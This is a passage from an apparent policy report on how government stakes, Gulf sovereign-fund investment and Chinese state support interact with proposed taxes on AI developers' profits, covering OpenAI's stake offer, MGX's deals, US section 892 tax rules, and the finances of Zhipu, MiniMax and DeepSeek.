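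In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had offered a 5% stake. Under the plan, other leading American developers would give the same share to a fund similar to Alaska's, which invests oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. Altman had discussed the stake with Trump, Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to a Reuters report carried by CTV News.

Anthropic was not part of these talks. A source told Reuters that the company and the administration had never discussed a stake, but The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Trump administration deny discussing a government stake* notes that neither made an official statement. Google and Meta had not indicated that they would join, according to Tom's Hardware. The talks were still "very preliminary" in July, with no agreed terms, and a deal would probably need an act of Congress.

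At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, a 5% stake was worth $42.6 billion. The same share of Anthropic at its November listing would have been worth $75 billion. For the owners, giving the government such a stake is equivalent to paying a tax of that size. Like Sanders's levy, it would take no cash from the company. It would also hardly change the return on new projects, because the government would bear the same share of their costs as it received of their gains, as it does under a cash-flow tax.

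After giving away 5%, the owners would break even if the company's value rose by 5.3%, or about $45 billion, and could come out ahead if it rose further. Mallaby thinks Altman is hoping for something like this. He argues that investors would see a stake as a sign that the government was on OpenAI's side and would steer contracts to it, which would help the company sell shares to the public. Patterson was sceptical, since OpenAI seemed to her to have plenty of access to capital. A Forrester analyst quoted by Reuters expected a stake to ease investors' fears of American regulation, but also to prompt other countries to demand stakes of their own.

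### Shareholder and regulator

A government that owns part of an AI developer profits when the developer grows. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* notes that even 2% of a $3 trillion company is worth $60 billion, giving the government a financial incentive to help such companies expand. This conflict of interest would be sharpest when officials decide whether a model is safe to release. If holding back a model cut OpenAI's value by 10%, a public fund with 5% of the shares would lose about $4.3 billion.

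Regulation was already affecting the companies when OpenAI's offer became public. A week earlier, OpenAI had delayed the wide release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request. Anthropic had suspended access to its most advanced models after the government ordered it to keep them from foreign nationals.

The government can block harmful decisions without the voting shares that Sanders and other supporters of public ownership want for that purpose. The administration held back both companies' models without owning shares in either company. A 5% stake would also give the government little power inside OpenAI, where a nonprofit foundation appoints and removes all the directors, according to Forkast.

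Supporters of public stakes have a stronger case on financial grounds. Hillman argues that taxpayers should share a company's gains when public support exposes them to its risks, as they did when the government profited from its warrants, or rights to buy shares, after rescuing the carmaker Chrysler in 1980. This argument applies better to Intel than to OpenAI, which the government has not rescued. Sacks objects to public ownership altogether, warning in Lichtenberg's *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (2026) that nationalising AI would speed up a "corporate-government fusion".

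The government already has an interest in these companies' profits through corporate income tax, which takes 21 cents of each dollar of taxable profit. A 5% stake in what remains is worth only about 4 cents more. A 50% profits tax would give the government a much larger interest in the industry's success than OpenAI's offer would. The critics' worry therefore applies to a profits tax too, but shares create a more immediate conflict. Their price can fall on the day a regulator acts, whereas a loss of tax revenue may take years to appear and is hard to trace to one decision. If households held the shares in personal accounts, as in some versions of the plan, millions of voters would see the loss.

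The government's incentives also depend on how many developers it holds shares in. If it held shares only in OpenAI, it would gain when OpenAI beat Anthropic or Google, and might favour OpenAI in contracts or approvals. If it held the same percentage of every leading developer, it would have less reason to care which one won. It might even want them to race less, since spending to overtake one another lowers their combined profit. But it would still want the industry to grow, which could make it reluctant to approve safety rules that slowed every developer.

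### Which support could cancel a profits tax

| Support | Size | Effect on the cost of frontier development | Who benefits most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission | Over $5 billion | Small | Universities and national laboratories |
| AI supercomputers, 2027 request | $1.2 billion | Small, unless developers share the machines | National laboratories and suppliers |
| Three Mile Island loan | About $20 million a year | Very small | Constellation |
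| Guarantee on $100 billion of data-centre debt (hypothetical) | $3.4 billion a year | Large | Borrowers and perhaps their tenants |
| Intel stake | $8.9 billion | Indirect, through chip supply | Intel and the government |
| Gift of 5% of OpenAI (proposed) | −$42.6 billion | None directly | The public fund |

The loan and guarantee figures estimate how much the borrower would save, and the minus sign marks value the company's owners would lose. Only the guarantee would be both large enough to offset much of a tax and likely to reach the developers that paid it, but the government has not offered one.

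The administration did not create the existing programmes in response to a tax on AI profits. It justified Genesis by the race for technological leadership, and the Intel money came from a law passed in 2022. OpenAI's offer is less clear. The Next Web interprets it as a hedge against Sanders's levy. Altman first raised the idea more than a year before that bill, so the bill cannot have inspired it, but the threat of losing half the company may have made a gift of 5% more attractive. If Congress accepted the gift in place of the levy, OpenAI's owners would keep shares that the levy would have taken, worth about $383 billion at the March valuation, and the government would give up most of the tax without spending any money.

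## Gulf sovereign money in American AI

The oil and gas states of the Gulf invest in American AI mainly through sovereign wealth funds, which are state-owned and invest public money, often from oil revenue. The funds buy shares in AI developers, so a tax on a developer's profits also reduces their returns. They could offset part of the tax only by accepting lower returns than private investors demand.

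### The funds

MGX, from Abu Dhabi in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), is the most active Gulf sovereign investor in frontier AI. Abu Dhabi conceived it in 2023, soon after ChatGPT launched, and it aims to manage more than $100 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi's $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026). Its founding partners are Mubadala, a sovereign fund with $385 billion, and G42, the emirate's leading AI company. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, chairs MGX and controls G42.

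MGX also manages outside investors' money. In the summer of 2026 it closed its first fund with $49 billion in commitments, $4 billion above its target. Dina (2026) reports in *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* that the money came from regional sovereign funds, pension funds and other large institutions, so Abu Dhabi did not supply all of it. Not all of it will go to frontier developers, because MGX also buys stakes in chip and data-centre businesses.

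The Qatar Investment Authority holds shares in Anthropic. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund backs Humain, which builds data centres in the kingdom and has invested in xAI. Kuwait's fund has joined the AI Infrastructure Partnership, a venture of the asset manager BlackRock, Microsoft, MGX and others that finances data centres and their power supply. The Kuwaiti fund's managing director said in BlackRock's announcement that the fund saw AI infrastructure as a driver of future growth.

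### What the funds have invested

News reports usually give the size of a whole funding round, which can be many times what a Gulf fund put in.

| Date | Investor and developer | Whole round | Gulf investor's own share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | MGX in xAI | $20 billion | – |
| February 2026 | MGX in Anthropic | $30 billion | – |
| February 2026 | Humain in xAI | $20 billion | $3 billion |
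| March 2026 | MGX in OpenAI | $122 billion | – |
| By June 2026 | MGX and Qatar in Anthropic | $65 billion | – |
| October 2026 (talks) | UAE funds in OpenAI | $30 billion | Up to $10 billion |
| November 2026 | MGX in Anthropic's listing | $81.3 billion | – |

A dash means the investor's own share is not public. Humain joined the same xAI round as MGX. MGX co-led Anthropic's February round and OpenAI's March round. The latter was its fifth follow-on investment in OpenAI. Zawya's *Qatar's QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round* reports the Qatari fund's second investment.

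Varghese reports in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* that MGX had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion on its Anthropic stake at the close on 19 November, the first day of trading. The stake must have been worth more than the gain, so at a valuation of $1.5 trillion MGX owned at least 1.3% of the company.

MGX's gain also allows a rough estimate of what it paid. Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in February to $1.5 trillion in November. Allowing for the new shares Anthropic sold in between, each share gained roughly two and a half times its February price. If MGX had bought its whole stake in February, a $20 billion gain would imply a cost of about $8 billion. MGX bought some shares earlier and some later, so the true cost could be lower or higher. A cost of $8 billion would be only about 6% of the $141 billion that Anthropic had raised by October.

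The funding round OpenAI was discussing in the autumn would give the Gulf a larger role. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock*, reports that MGX was discussing a group of UAE funds that might supply up to $10 billion, a third of the $30 billion round. OpenAI proposed a valuation of about $1.4 trillion before the new money, compared with $852 billion in March. The talks were unsettled in early October, so the investment was not certain.

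### Data centres and chip licences

Gulf governments also want computing power at home. In May 2025 the American and Emirati presidents unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called it the largest such deployment outside the United States. Its first phase is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank for $30 billion.

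Nagraj (2026) reports in *UAE–US AI Campus* that two buildings for the first 200 megawatts were complete by early December. Those 200 megawatts are a fifth of Stargate UAE's planned capacity and 4% of the whole campus's.

Officials now expect to spread the later phases of Stargate UAE across the country, with air defences and some buildings underground, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Iran began firing missiles and drones at its Gulf neighbours after the United States and Israel attacked it in February 2026. In March the strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. G42 says work is progressing as planned.

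Saudi Arabia's plans are at an earlier stage. Humain wants more than 6 gigawatts of capacity in the kingdom and says it is on schedule despite the war. *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), an article in the Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah, reports that Humain is seeking an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors. At Stargate UAE's cost of $30 billion per gigawatt, 6 gigawatts would cost $180 billion, so the initial $2.5 billion would pay for less than 2% of the plan.

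All these projects need American permission, because exporting Nvidia's most advanced chips to the Gulf requires a licence. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips to each of G42 and Humain. If each chip uses about 2 kilowatts, including cooling, 35,000 of them would need 70 megawatts, about a third of the capacity in the first two Abu Dhabi buildings. Washington has since relaxed its export curbs on the UAE, following the country's support in the Iran conflict, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

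In return, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States. American officials said in 2025 that the UAE would build or finance American data centres at least as large as those it built at home. If it has to match capacity only as it builds, the first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi would require it to back only 200 megawatts in the United States.

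The Gulf states are also customers of American AI companies. On 2 November 2026 OpenAI signed four agreements in Abu Dhabi. One is a pilot that helps officials check permit applications, and another will help Mubadala analyse investments. A third is a five-year deal with a G42 subsidiary to supply OpenAI's models to government, businesses and schools (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*). The permit system runs on chips inside the UAE. Much of the Gulf's new computing power may likewise serve local users instead of training new models, although the same chips can often do both.

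### How a lower required return could offset a tax

Suppose an investor wants 15% a year after tax, and the tax falls on the project's whole return, with no deduction for the cost of the investment. The project must then earn 15% divided by (1 − t) before tax, where t is the tax rate. That is 19% at a 21% tax rate and 30% at a 50% tax rate. Projects that earn between 19% and 30% would therefore be funded only at the lower tax rate.

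A sovereign fund could still finance these projects by accepting a lower return. A project that earns 19% before tax earns 9.5% after a 50% tax. An investor who accepts 9.5% will therefore fund everything that a private investor would have funded at the lower tax rate, and the tax will not slow development.

The concession costs the fund 5.5 percentage points a year, or $550 million on every $10 billion invested. If MGX accepted it on all $49 billion in its first fund, it would forgo about $2.7 billion a year. Raising the tax rate from 21% to 50% would take a similar amount, $2.9 billion, from an annual profit of $10 billion. Anthropic's adjusted profit ran at about that annual rate in the third quarter. But MGX has already spread the fund over 14 companies.

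Sovereign funds usually supply only part of the money. Suppose UAE funds provide a third of a round, and the other investors still insist on 15%. For the average required return to fall to 9.5%, the UAE funds would have to accept a loss of about 1.5% a year:

(1/3)(−1.5%) + (2/3)(15%) ≈ 9.5%

The developer would also have to give the two groups different terms, since holders of the same shares earn the same return. If everyone buys the same shares for the same price, it must be low enough to attract the most reluctant investor whose money the developer needs. In that case, Gulf money lowers the cost of capital only if there is enough of it to replace the investors who would leave after a tax.

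A fund can also subsidise a developer by paying too much for its shares. If the UAE funds put $10 billion into OpenAI's $30 billion round at a pre-money valuation of $1.4 trillion, they would own about 0.7% of a company valued at $1.43 trillion. If the company's true value after the round were only $1.23 trillion, their shares would be worth $8.6 billion and the subsidy would be $1.4 billion. Nobody can observe the true value of a private company, so allegations of this kind of subsidy are hard to prove.

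These calculations assume a tax without deductions. Under a cash-flow tax with full refunds, the project would still earn 19% on the investor's share, so no investor would need to accept a lower return.

### Do the funds accept lower returns?

MGX describes itself as an ordinary investor. Its spokesperson told Bloomberg that buying over several rounds had kept its average entry price for Anthropic attractive. In a statement on the new fund, quoted by Reddy in the newspaper Aletihad, MGX promised "disciplined investments". Any firm raising money from outsiders would say this, but having outside investors also makes it harder for MGX to sacrifice returns to win Abu Dhabi more influence over AI, because a foreign pension fund would gain nothing from that influence.

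Private investors also joined MGX in its largest deals. In the OpenAI talks, BlackRock, the University of California's endowment and the venture firms Thrive Capital and Andreessen Horowitz were considering investing in the same round. If investors with no Gulf interests pay the same price on the same terms, the price probably contains little strategic subsidy. But OpenAI presented its price as fixed and chose no lead investor, who would normally negotiate the valuation. The UAE funds might have been willing to pay a price that a lead investor would have bargained down.

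The large gain on Anthropic does not show what MGX expected when it bought the shares or the lowest return it would have accepted.

Abu Dhabi has strategic reasons to invest. It wants to depend less on oil and play a leading role in AI, and its agreement with Washington links investment to chips. Suppose the UAE puts $10 billion into American data centres that return 9.5% instead of 15%. It gives up $550 million a year, but it may gain more if the deal secures chips it could not otherwise buy. The American government would then have used export licences to get the UAE to subsidise American computing power, without spending any public money itself. An administration that wanted to offset a tax on AI profits could demand more investment in return for the next licences.

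Research on other sovereign funds gives some reason to suspect that politics influences how they invest. *The Investment Strategies of Sovereign Wealth Funds* (Bernstein, Lerner and Schoar, 2013) found that funds with politicians involved in their management were more likely to invest at home and tended to buy into industries with high share prices relative to earnings, whose valuations then fell. Funds that used external managers did better. A senior official chairs MGX and its fund has outside investors, so it has features of both groups. The study covers deals made before the AI boom and does not estimate what return any fund would accept.

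MGX can also invest outside the United States. It plans data centres in France with the developer Mistral and the French state investment bank, and has explored a deal for a data-centre company in Singapore. If American taxes cut its return on a project to 9.5% while projects elsewhere still offered 15%, it would lose as much by staying as any other investor would.

### Why section 892 does not cancel a profits tax

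Section 892 of the US tax code exempts foreign governments from US income tax on dividends, interest and gains from stocks, bonds and other securities, which can look like an escape from a tax on AI profits. *Income of Foreign Governments and of International Organizations* (IRS, 2025), the final regulations issued in December 2025, sets out the exceptions: income from commercial activity and income from a "controlled commercial entity". Such an entity is a business in which the foreign government holds at least 50% by value or votes, or otherwise has effective control (Federal Register, 2025).

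The exemption covers only the shareholder's tax. A profits tax falls on the company before it pays shareholders, so a fund that owns a few per cent of OpenAI bears its share of that tax like any other shareholder. Suppose a developer makes a profit of $100 and pays out whatever remains after tax. An ordinary foreign shareholder from a country without a tax treaty usually pays 30% of the dividend in American withholding tax.

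| Out of $100 of company profit | Company tax 21% | Company tax 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Left after company tax | 79.00 | 50.00 |
| Ordinary foreign shareholder keeps | 55.30 | 35.00 |
| Exempt foreign government keeps | 79.00 | 50.00 |
| Value of the exemption | 23.70 | 15.00 |

The higher company tax costs the exempt government $29 and the ordinary shareholder $20.30. Each loses about 37% of what it had before, and the exemption becomes less valuable. Section 892 lets a sovereign fund accept a lower company-level return than a taxed foreign investor can, with or without the new tax. The exemption gives the fund little advantage over American pension funds and university endowments, which are also mostly tax-exempt.

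The section 892 exemption currently matters even less for AI shares, because fast-growing developers seldom pay dividends and foreign investors generally owe no American tax on gains from selling shares anyway. It also would not protect a fund from Sanders's share levy, which would fall on the company. If the levy took half of Anthropic's shares, MGX's stake of more than $20 billion would lose half its value.

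Legal structure also matters when a fund invests alongside others. The regulations treat a separate company as part of a foreign government only if a single government wholly owns and controls it. A government's investment in MGX's fund does not extend the exemption to the private investors. If the fund is a partnership, a sovereign investor may still claim the exemption for its own share of qualifying income.

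The proposals on loans and control have caused more argument. In December 2025 the Treasury also proposed that buying debt should count as commercial activity unless it met certain tests. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), a government could fail these tests by negotiating even one private loan to a company in which it held no shares. Another proposal would define effective control broadly, counting contracts, business relationships and regulatory powers as well as votes. Both proposals matter for AI because data centres borrow heavily and a Gulf government may be a developer's shareholder, customer and regulator at once.

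Sovereign investors objected, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent promised in January 2026 to preserve "established market practices". A revised proposal published on 1 June would keep the old rules for existing holdings and apply the new ones no sooner than 90 days after the final rules are published. In that notice (Federal Register, 2026), the Treasury refers to a "general policy to support current and future sovereign wealth fund investment". The changes concern who qualifies for the exemption, so even a generous final version would not affect a tax on the developer.

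### Objections to Gulf money

In July 2025, Wired published a leaked message in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told staff that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. He argued for taking the money but raised many of the objections to it. He wrote that it would probably enrich dictators, which he called a real downside. He also expected critics to accuse Anthropic of hypocrisy, since it had opposed building large AI clusters in the Gulf, arguing that authoritarian governments could use the technology for military dominance.

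Amodei's worry about influence bears most directly on how a developer behaves. A fund without a board seat can still hint that it will invest in the next round, and a company that needs the money may hesitate to offend it. He called this soft power, and his answer was to accept only narrow financial investments and refuse if a fund asked for more.

Amodei defended the decision mainly on competitive grounds. He estimated that the region had $100 billion or more to invest and wrote that staying at the frontier would be much harder without it. He argued that it is consistent for a company to want a rule against taking such money and still take it once its rivals do. He also wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle on which to run a business. His argument shows how a race can weaken a company's standards, since each rival can make the same case.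 It also gives some support to the claim that Gulf capital speeds up AI, because he expected Anthropic to fall behind without it.

That dependence has since weakened. Anthropic already had large reserves before its listing, and investors ordered close to seven times the shares on offer, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Gulf News. A company that can raise money on the stock market depends less on any one fund. OpenAI has delayed its listing until 2027 at the earliest, so it still relies on private rounds. UAE funds might provide a third of the next one, and the UAE government also hosts one of OpenAI's largest foreign data-centre projects and buys its products.

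Formal control is a smaller risk because ordinary shareholders have little power at either Anthropic or OpenAI. American authorities can review even small foreign investments if they bring board seats or access to sensitive technology. Section 892 also gives a sovereign fund a tax reason to avoid effective control. None of this prevents informal pressure, which would be hard for regulators or the public to detect.

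Critics fear that advanced chips sent to the Gulf could reach China, where G42 once had close partners. Supporters of the agreement reply that licences give Washington continuing leverage, and that the UAE might otherwise have bought Chinese systems. The Iranian strikes added the danger that an enemy could destroy the data centres. Moving them underground reduces that risk but may raise the cost of computing there.

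### How much of a tax Gulf money could offset

The $10 billion in Gulf investment under discussion in October would cover nearly half of OpenAI's operating loss for 2025. But only the amount Gulf investors pay above what other investors would pay is a subsidy.

Gulf money speeds up AI development mainly when a developer is short of finance. OpenAI loses money and may use new capital to rent more computing power immediately. Anthropic has more cash than it can immediately spend, so it would probably change its plans less. Money for Stargate UAE and Humain's data centres helps a frontier developer only if the developer can use the capacity cheaply. War damage, insurance and air defences may make Gulf computing more expensive.

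MGX owns shares in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, so it is at least invested in the companies that would pay the tax. Like a government with a stake in every leading developer, it has less reason to care which of them wins, but it still profits if the whole industry grows faster.

Abu Dhabi created MGX years before the American bills on AI profits, and most of its known purchases came before Sanders released his text in June 2026. Anthropic's listing and OpenAI's talks came later, but that year's rising valuations can explain them without a tax that Congress had not passed. There would be evidence of an offset if Gulf funds bought after a tax took effect at prices that private investors had refused, or if Washington granted chips in exchange for such purchases.

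## State support for AI in China

The Chinese state supports AI with investment funds, vouchers, cheap electricity, tax relief and its own purchases. Ministries, provinces, cities and state-owned companies all run programmes, and the same money can appear in more than one. An American tax on AI profits would not apply to most Chinese developers, so this support could not make up for returns lost to the tax. It could still help Chinese developers catch up if American ones slowed down.

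### Investment funds

The largest fund is the third phase of the national chip fund, which the government set up in May 2024 with 344 billion yuan (about $51 billion at the late-2026 rate of roughly 6.7 yuan to the dollar). It invests in chipmaking because American export controls have kept the most advanced chips and chipmaking machines out of China since 2022.

The National AI Industry Investment Fund followed in January 2025 with 60 billion yuan. Almost all of this money came from the chip fund, according to the Sina commentary *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026). Adding the two funds together therefore counts nearly all of the 60 billion yuan twice. The AI fund can invest an average of about 4.6 billion yuan a year over its planned 13-year life.

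An industry ministry official said in October 2026 that the AI fund had invested in a number of good projects, but did not name them. Caixin's *工信部：600亿元国家AI基金投出一批项目 人工智能企业超6600家* (2026) lists three public direct investments. The fund put about 0.98 billion yuan into DeepSeek and 1.4 billion into Kling AI, Kuaishou's video-generation business, and joined a funding round for Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. Sina searched company registers and press reports and found about 16 investments from the fund's first 21 months, but could trace only 5.4 billion yuan, or 9% of the fund.

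| Fund | Size, billion yuan | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| National chip fund, third phase | 344 | Chipmaking, and nearly all the money in the AI fund |
| National AI fund | 60 | AI only |
| National venture guidance fund | 100 from central government | Start-ups in many industries |
| China Internet Investment Fund | 100 planned, 30 paid in | At least 36 of 100 companies are in AI |
| China Mobile's fund | 26 | About 43 of 58 projects are in AI, robotics or quantum technology |

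The venture guidance fund opened in December 2025. The government hopes that its 100 billion yuan will attract up to 1 trillion yuan from local governments and private investors over 20 years. Such targets, like American contract ceilings, can far exceed the money available. For example, the China Internet Investment Fund, which the internet regulator and the finance ministry founded in 2017, has received less than a third of its planned capital.

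The AI fund paid 0.98 billion yuan for 0.28% of DeepSeek, which matches the round's valuation of 350 billion yuan. Private companies invested much more in the same round, so there is little sign of a subsidy in the price.

### Vouchers, electricity and public customers

Local vouchers lower the cost of development more directly. In Shanghai, a company can claim a subsidy for renting computing power, using another company's model or buying training data. The rules from 上海市经济信息化委 (2026), the city's economy and information technology commission, require the supplier to be independent of the company and rule out other city subsidies for the same project. Companies claiming for computing must submit logs of each task. In the sample form, a company rents 128 chips for 90 days and uses 88% of the time it has paid for.

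In the model of a developer's spending, a computing voucher raises s, the share of costs that the government pays, which encourages more research until the developer reaches the voucher's limit. The model vouchers go to customers, but they also increase demand for AI models from developers such as MiniMax, whose models appear in the sample form.

The subsidies are modest for a frontier developer. Shanghai announced 1 billion yuan of vouchers in 2025, including 600 million for computing. If the developer Zhipu had received all the computing vouchers, they would have covered 19% of its research spending that year.

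The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting power bills by up to half for data centres that used Chinese chips, which need more electricity than Nvidia's for the same work. If a Chinese chip used 40% more, a 50% discount on electricity would make its power bill 30% lower than that of an Nvidia chip at full price (1.4 × 0.5 = 0.7).

Zhipu runs its models for customers on more than 100,000 domestic chips. If each chip used 1 kilowatt, including cooling, and the subsidy saved 0.3 yuan per kilowatt-hour, the saving would be about 260 million yuan a year. That equals 6% of Zhipu's research spending at its rate in the first half of 2026. Zhipu mostly buys computing as a service, so its suppliers might keep part of the saving.

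The government also decides where much of the computing power is located. Its "Eastern Data, Western Computing" programme, launched in 2022, designated eight hubs and steers data centres towards inland provinces with cheaper land and electricity. Local governments and state-owned telecoms companies build some of the centres.

The AI Plus programme of August 2025 tries to increase demand for AI. It aims for more than 70% of the population to use AI devices and agents by 2027, and the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 continues it. Ministries and state-owned companies are expected to find uses for AI in their own work, which makes them potential customers. State-owned China Mobile is also an investor. Its fund backed a quantum-computing company that already supplied its cloud business, and the two companies then began joint research, according to Sina.

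### Tax relief for profitable companies

China's ordinary corporate tax rate is 25%, but companies with a "High and New Technology Enterprise" certificate pay 15%. Companies can also deduct twice what they spend on qualifying research. If a certified company makes a profit of 1 billion yuan after spending 500 million on qualifying research, it can deduct that 500 million a second time and pay 15% tax on the remaining 500 million, which is 75 million yuan. Without either benefit, it would pay 250 million.

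| Tax treatment | Taxable income, million yuan | Tax, million yuan |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rate, no additional deduction | 1,000 | 250 |
| 15% rate only | 1,000 | 150 |
| Additional deduction only | 500 | 125 |
| Both | 500 | 75 |

Together, the two reliefs reduce the company's tax by 70%, to 7.5% of its profit. However, the lower rate makes each deduction less valuable. With the additional deduction, another yuan of research costs the company 50 fen (half a yuan) after tax at the 25% rate, but 70 fen at the 15% rate.

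The combined effect is still a subsidy for research, because the company keeps 85% of the profit from a successful model but pays only 70% of the cost of developing it. In the earlier example, where the winner's taxable rewards total $120 billion, the effective prize would be about $146 billion (120 × 0.85 / 0.70), compared with $120 billion under a single full deduction.

An unprofitable company gets much less. Suppose another certified company also spends 500 million yuan on research but loses 400 million. It pays no tax either way, so the additional deduction only raises the loss it can carry forward from 400 million to 900 million. If it first uses the additional deduction five years later, it will save 75 million yuan in tax, worth about 51 million today at a discount rate of 8%. Certified companies can carry losses forward for ten years, so the deduction saves it nothing if it makes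 no profit in that time.

Zhipu, which listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 as Knowledge Atlas Technology, reported no income tax for 2024 or 2025 in its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*. At the ordinary rate, its 2025 loss would have been worth up to 1.18 billion yuan in future tax savings. For now, the certificate that gives some of its subsidiaries a 15% rate makes Zhipu's losses less valuable. The lower rate reduced the 2025 figure by 446 million yuan, while the additional research deduction added only 139 million.

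### The finances of Zhipu and MiniMax

MiniMax, another developer of general-purpose models, listed in Hong Kong in the same month as Zhipu. Both spend far more than they earn.

| Company and period | Revenue | Research spending | Loss before tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu, 2025 | 724 million yuan | 3,180 million yuan | 4,718 million yuan |
| Zhipu, first half of 2026 | 954 million yuan | 2,131 million yuan | 2,072 million yuan |
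| MiniMax, 2024 | $31 million | – | $465 million |
| MiniMax, 2025 | $79 million | – | $1,872 million |

A dash means no figure is given here. Zhipu's figures for 2026 come from the *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* of Z.AI, the company's new English name. The loss reported for that period is the net loss, but Zhipu has not been paying income tax. MiniMax's figures come from its *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

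As with Anthropic, the losses Zhipu and MiniMax report are larger than what they lose running their businesses. Zhipu's adjusted loss for 2025, which excludes share-based pay, listing costs and changes in the recorded value of investors' shares, was 3.18 billion yuan. MiniMax reported a loss of $512 million for the first nine months of 2025 but an adjusted loss of $186 million, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Developer MiniMax Launches Hong Kong IPO, Targets Jan. 9 Debut*.

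Grants pay for little of Zhipu's research. Its "other income", where companies usually report grants, totaled 14.8 million yuan in 2025, or 0.5% of research spending. Companies often record grants they have received but not yet earned as deferred income, which rose by 145 million yuan at Zhipu. Even if both sums were entirely grants, they would equal only 5% of its research spending.

Bank loans could contain a further hidden subsidy, since state-owned banks dominate Chinese lending. Zhipu owed banks 689 million yuan at the end of 2025. If it paid two percentage points less than the market rate, it would save about 14 million yuan a year. It also had 5.2 billion yuan of unused bank credit. Because its losses are so large, access to that credit may matter more than a lower interest rate.

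State shareholders have been more important to Zhipu than grants. Before its listing, it raised more than 8.3 billion yuan from state-owned and private investors in eight rounds, according to the investment platform Webull. Reuters reported in March 2025 that investors linked to the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu had put in about 1.8 billion yuan that month. Without these investors, Zhipu might have had to spend less or sell its shares at a lower price.

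MiniMax went public at the same time as Zhipu but had much less state money behind it, relying more on private technology companies. Yicai Global's *China's MiniMax to Become Fastest AI Firm to Go Public* reports, citing the prospectus, that Alibaba held 13.7%, the games company miHoYo 6.4% and Tencent 2.6%.

Almost all of Zhipu's recent growth came from paid online access, so public procurement does not explain it either. Revenue from online access rose from 29 million yuan in the first half of 2025 to 825 million in the first half of 2026. Government bodies and state-owned companies often want a model installed on their own machines to keep their data secure, but such installations fell from 74% of Zhipu's revenue in 2025 to less than 14% in the first half of 2026.

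Both companies now expect stock market investors to finance their losses. Zhipu raised about 4.5 billion yuan in Hong Kong and plans to raise another 15 billion in Shanghai, where MiniMax is also considering a listing, according to Caixin Global (2026). State regulators also helped, at no cost to the treasury, by deciding in 2025 to let more unprofitable AI companies list on Shanghai's technology market.

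### DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent

DeepSeek had no outside investors when it became China's best-known AI developer. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, financed it through his hedge fund, High-Flyer, until it raised about 50 billion yuan in mid-2026. Liang supplied about 20 billion yuan of that, Tencent 10 billion and the battery maker CATL 5 billion, according to China Money Network's *DeepSeek Nears $12 Billion Funding Round Supported by Tencent and CATL* (2026). The national AI fund's share was about 2%. Jiang's *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (2026) describes Liang's decision to lead the round as a way of keeping control.

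The state took a larger interest in DeepSeek's next funding round, in October. China Daily's *DeepSeek nears $15 billion funding round backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026) reports that the company first sought 50 billion yuan, then raised its target to about 100 billion. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reports that some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions joined Tencent and other technology investors. The amount the state investors contributed is not public. By then, DeepSeek was already earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year.

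Alibaba and Tencent can pay for AI out of the profits from their shopping, games and advertising businesses. Alibaba announced in February 2025 that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud computing and AI infrastructure over three years. That is about 127 billion yuan a year, more than twice the national AI fund's entire capital. Tencent's capital spending in 2024 was about 77 billion yuan, though not all of it was for AI.

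Profitable groups such as these also gain the most from China's tax reliefs, as Google and Meta do from the American ones. They pass on some of the benefit by investing in specialist developers. Tencent has bought shares in both DeepSeek and MiniMax, so lower taxes on Tencent leave it more money to invest in companies that pay no tax.

### Estimates of total state spending

Estimates of what the Chinese state spends on AI range from a few billion dollars a year to more than $50 billion. Acharya and Arnold, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, put public spending on AI research at between $2.0 billion and $8.4 billion in 2018. Bank of America forecast in 2025 that AI capital spending in China would reach 600 to 700 billion yuan that year. Up to 400 billion yuan (more than $50 billion) of this would come from government and about $24 billion from the large internet companies.

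The two figures differ mainly because Acharya and Arnold counted research funding, while Bank of America's figure covers capital spending, including data centres and their equipment. Spending also grew between 2018 and 2025.

The Chinese state also supports AI companies by buying shares in them. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) reports that government funds invested $184 billion in more than 9,600 AI companies between 2000 and 2023. That averages about $19 million per company, and many of the companies only use AI in their products. Unlike with a grant, the state may get this money back when it sells the shares.

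Private spending is just as hard to count. Stanford University's AI Index put private investment in Chinese AI companies at $9.3 billion in 2024, compared with $109.1 billion in the United States. The Chinese figure excludes what Alibaba and Tencent spend on their own data centres. It is also out of date, since DeepSeek alone raised more than that in October 2026.

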